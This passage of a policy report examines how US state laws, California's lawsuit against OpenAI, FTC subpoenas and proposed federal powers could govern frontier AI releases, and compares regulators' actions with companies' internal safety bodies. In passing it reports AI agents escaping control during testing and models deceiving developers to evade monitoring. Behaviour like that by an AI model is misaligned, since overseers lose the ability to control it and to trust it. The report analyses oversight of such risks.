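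The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company could be penalized for releasing a model that its own rules forbid, but not for having weak rules. It can also change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

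New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. The ban would have let the state ask a court to stop such a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the rest closer to California's law.

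New York's law will require AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and will create an office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies with enough revenue to fall under the law, so the duty to report will probably matter more than the fines.

### California's lawsuit and the FTC's subpoenas

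California used older and broader laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The state called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

One allegation in California's complaint against OpenAI is that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging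 Face hack*, 2026).

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, for each violation of its unfair competition law. The law gives judges a lot of room to decide what counts as a violation. If a court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the penalty would be about $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion.

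The court orders that California has requested could affect products more. A judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors models, and unlike the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, that order would be binding. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. But the state sued nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A court can act before it decides the case by issuing a preliminary injunction, if the state persuades it that waiting would be dangerous.

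The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is still gathering evidence. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could change how the company designs its models.

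The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can't approve models, but it has removed products from use. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both companies agreed to these terms in settlements, after they had already used the technology for some time.

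The FTC can compare a company's behaviour with its safety framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI promised a safeguard and did not provide it, the agency might call that deception. Companies may respond by promising less, which would also leave their own safety staff with fewer commitments to cite in an argument about a launch.

### Proposals for a federal power to block

The federal government tests advanced models before release only if the developer agrees, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Government testers can find flaws the developer missed, and a company would hesitate to ignore a serious warning, but it could legally release the model anyway.

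In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan covers training as well as release, so, unlike a release veto, it could have applied to the tests in which OpenAI's models broke out.

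A bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker. Politico published it in October, and The Next Web then reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

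The bill's standard of proof would decide most cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials estimate a 5% chance that a model will cause $200 billion of damage, and that delaying its release for two months would cost the public $2 billion in lost benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the delay is worth it if two months is enough to remove the danger. But a judge who read the bill as requiring a catastrophe to be more likely than not would have to allow the release. The word "imminent" is another obstacle, because criminals might take months to learn how to misuse a model.

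A high standard protects companies from mistaken or politically motivated officials, and blocking a useful model does harm. Courts can also issue orders quickly in an emergency. But the government would have to prove its case about a model that the company knows far better.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in a bill they introduced in September 2025. It would bar a company from releasing an advanced AI system until it had taken part in a federal testing programme and provided the required information, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. A company that withheld evidence would therefore delay its own release, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would probably gain time.

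David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the size of the company. If testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, so a rule requiring them would cost it little extra.

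Congress could avoid much of this by exempting smaller developers, as California does. A waiting period would also affect the companies with the strongest models first, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. The objection is stronger against a regulator that licenses every developer than against one that checks only the few most capable models.

Established companies can also benefit from weak rules. They would gain a lot from a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and left the government with a power it could hardly ever use. Anthropic's draft was open to the criticism that it was such a law, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

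### Regulators compared with internal bodies

| Authority | Product | What the authority did | What changed for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante, 2023 | ChatGPT | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | No service for about four weeks, then new privacy and age controls |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, 2023 | Google Bard | Asked for missing documents | EU launch about a month late, with more privacy controls |
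| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, 2024 | Meta AI | Asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts | No assistant in the EU until March 2025, partly by Meta's choice |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Grok | Blocked it | No service for 22 and 12 days; X restricted image editing worldwide |
| China's internet regulator, since 2023 | Public chatbots | Requires tests and registration | No lawful public release without registration |
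| EU AI Office, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Demanded information | Nothing known |
| California, 2026 | OpenAI models | Sued | Nothing yet |
| FTC, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Issued subpoenas | Nothing known |

In publicly known cases, regulators have forced changes on reluctant companies more often than internal bodies have. OpenAI did not want to take ChatGPT offline in Italy, and nothing Google had announced suggested that it wanted to postpone Bard. Kolter's two requests for delay are the closest internal equivalent, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's executives resisted them.

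This comparison overstates regulators' relative influence, because their orders are usually public and most changes won by internal reviewers are not. Internal reviewers also see far more products. Across all launches, they have probably changed more than regulators have, mostly in small ways that executives accepted.

Regulators have succeeded in cases about privacy, sexual images, the protection of children and, in China, political speech. No public case shows a regulator delaying or withdrawing a model because it was too good at hacking or could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies themselves decided to hold back GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview on those grounds.

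Privacy regulators had an easier task than an official who wants to stop a model for its hacking ability, because they could already see the problem. The Garante could see that OpenAI had no age check for ChatGPT, and anyone could look at the pictures Grok made. An official assessing hacking ability has to understand tests that the developer designed and ran, and then defend a forecast about a harm that hasn't happened.

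A national ban also gives less protection against these dangers. When Italy stopped ChatGPT, it protected Italians' data even though the rest of the world kept using the service. If Italy had refused to admit a model with Critical hacking ability, someone elsewhere could still have used it to attack an Italian hospital. Only governments where the developers are based, or those whose markets are too valuable for the developers to lose, could do much to reduce that risk. The American federal government still has no power to refuse a release.
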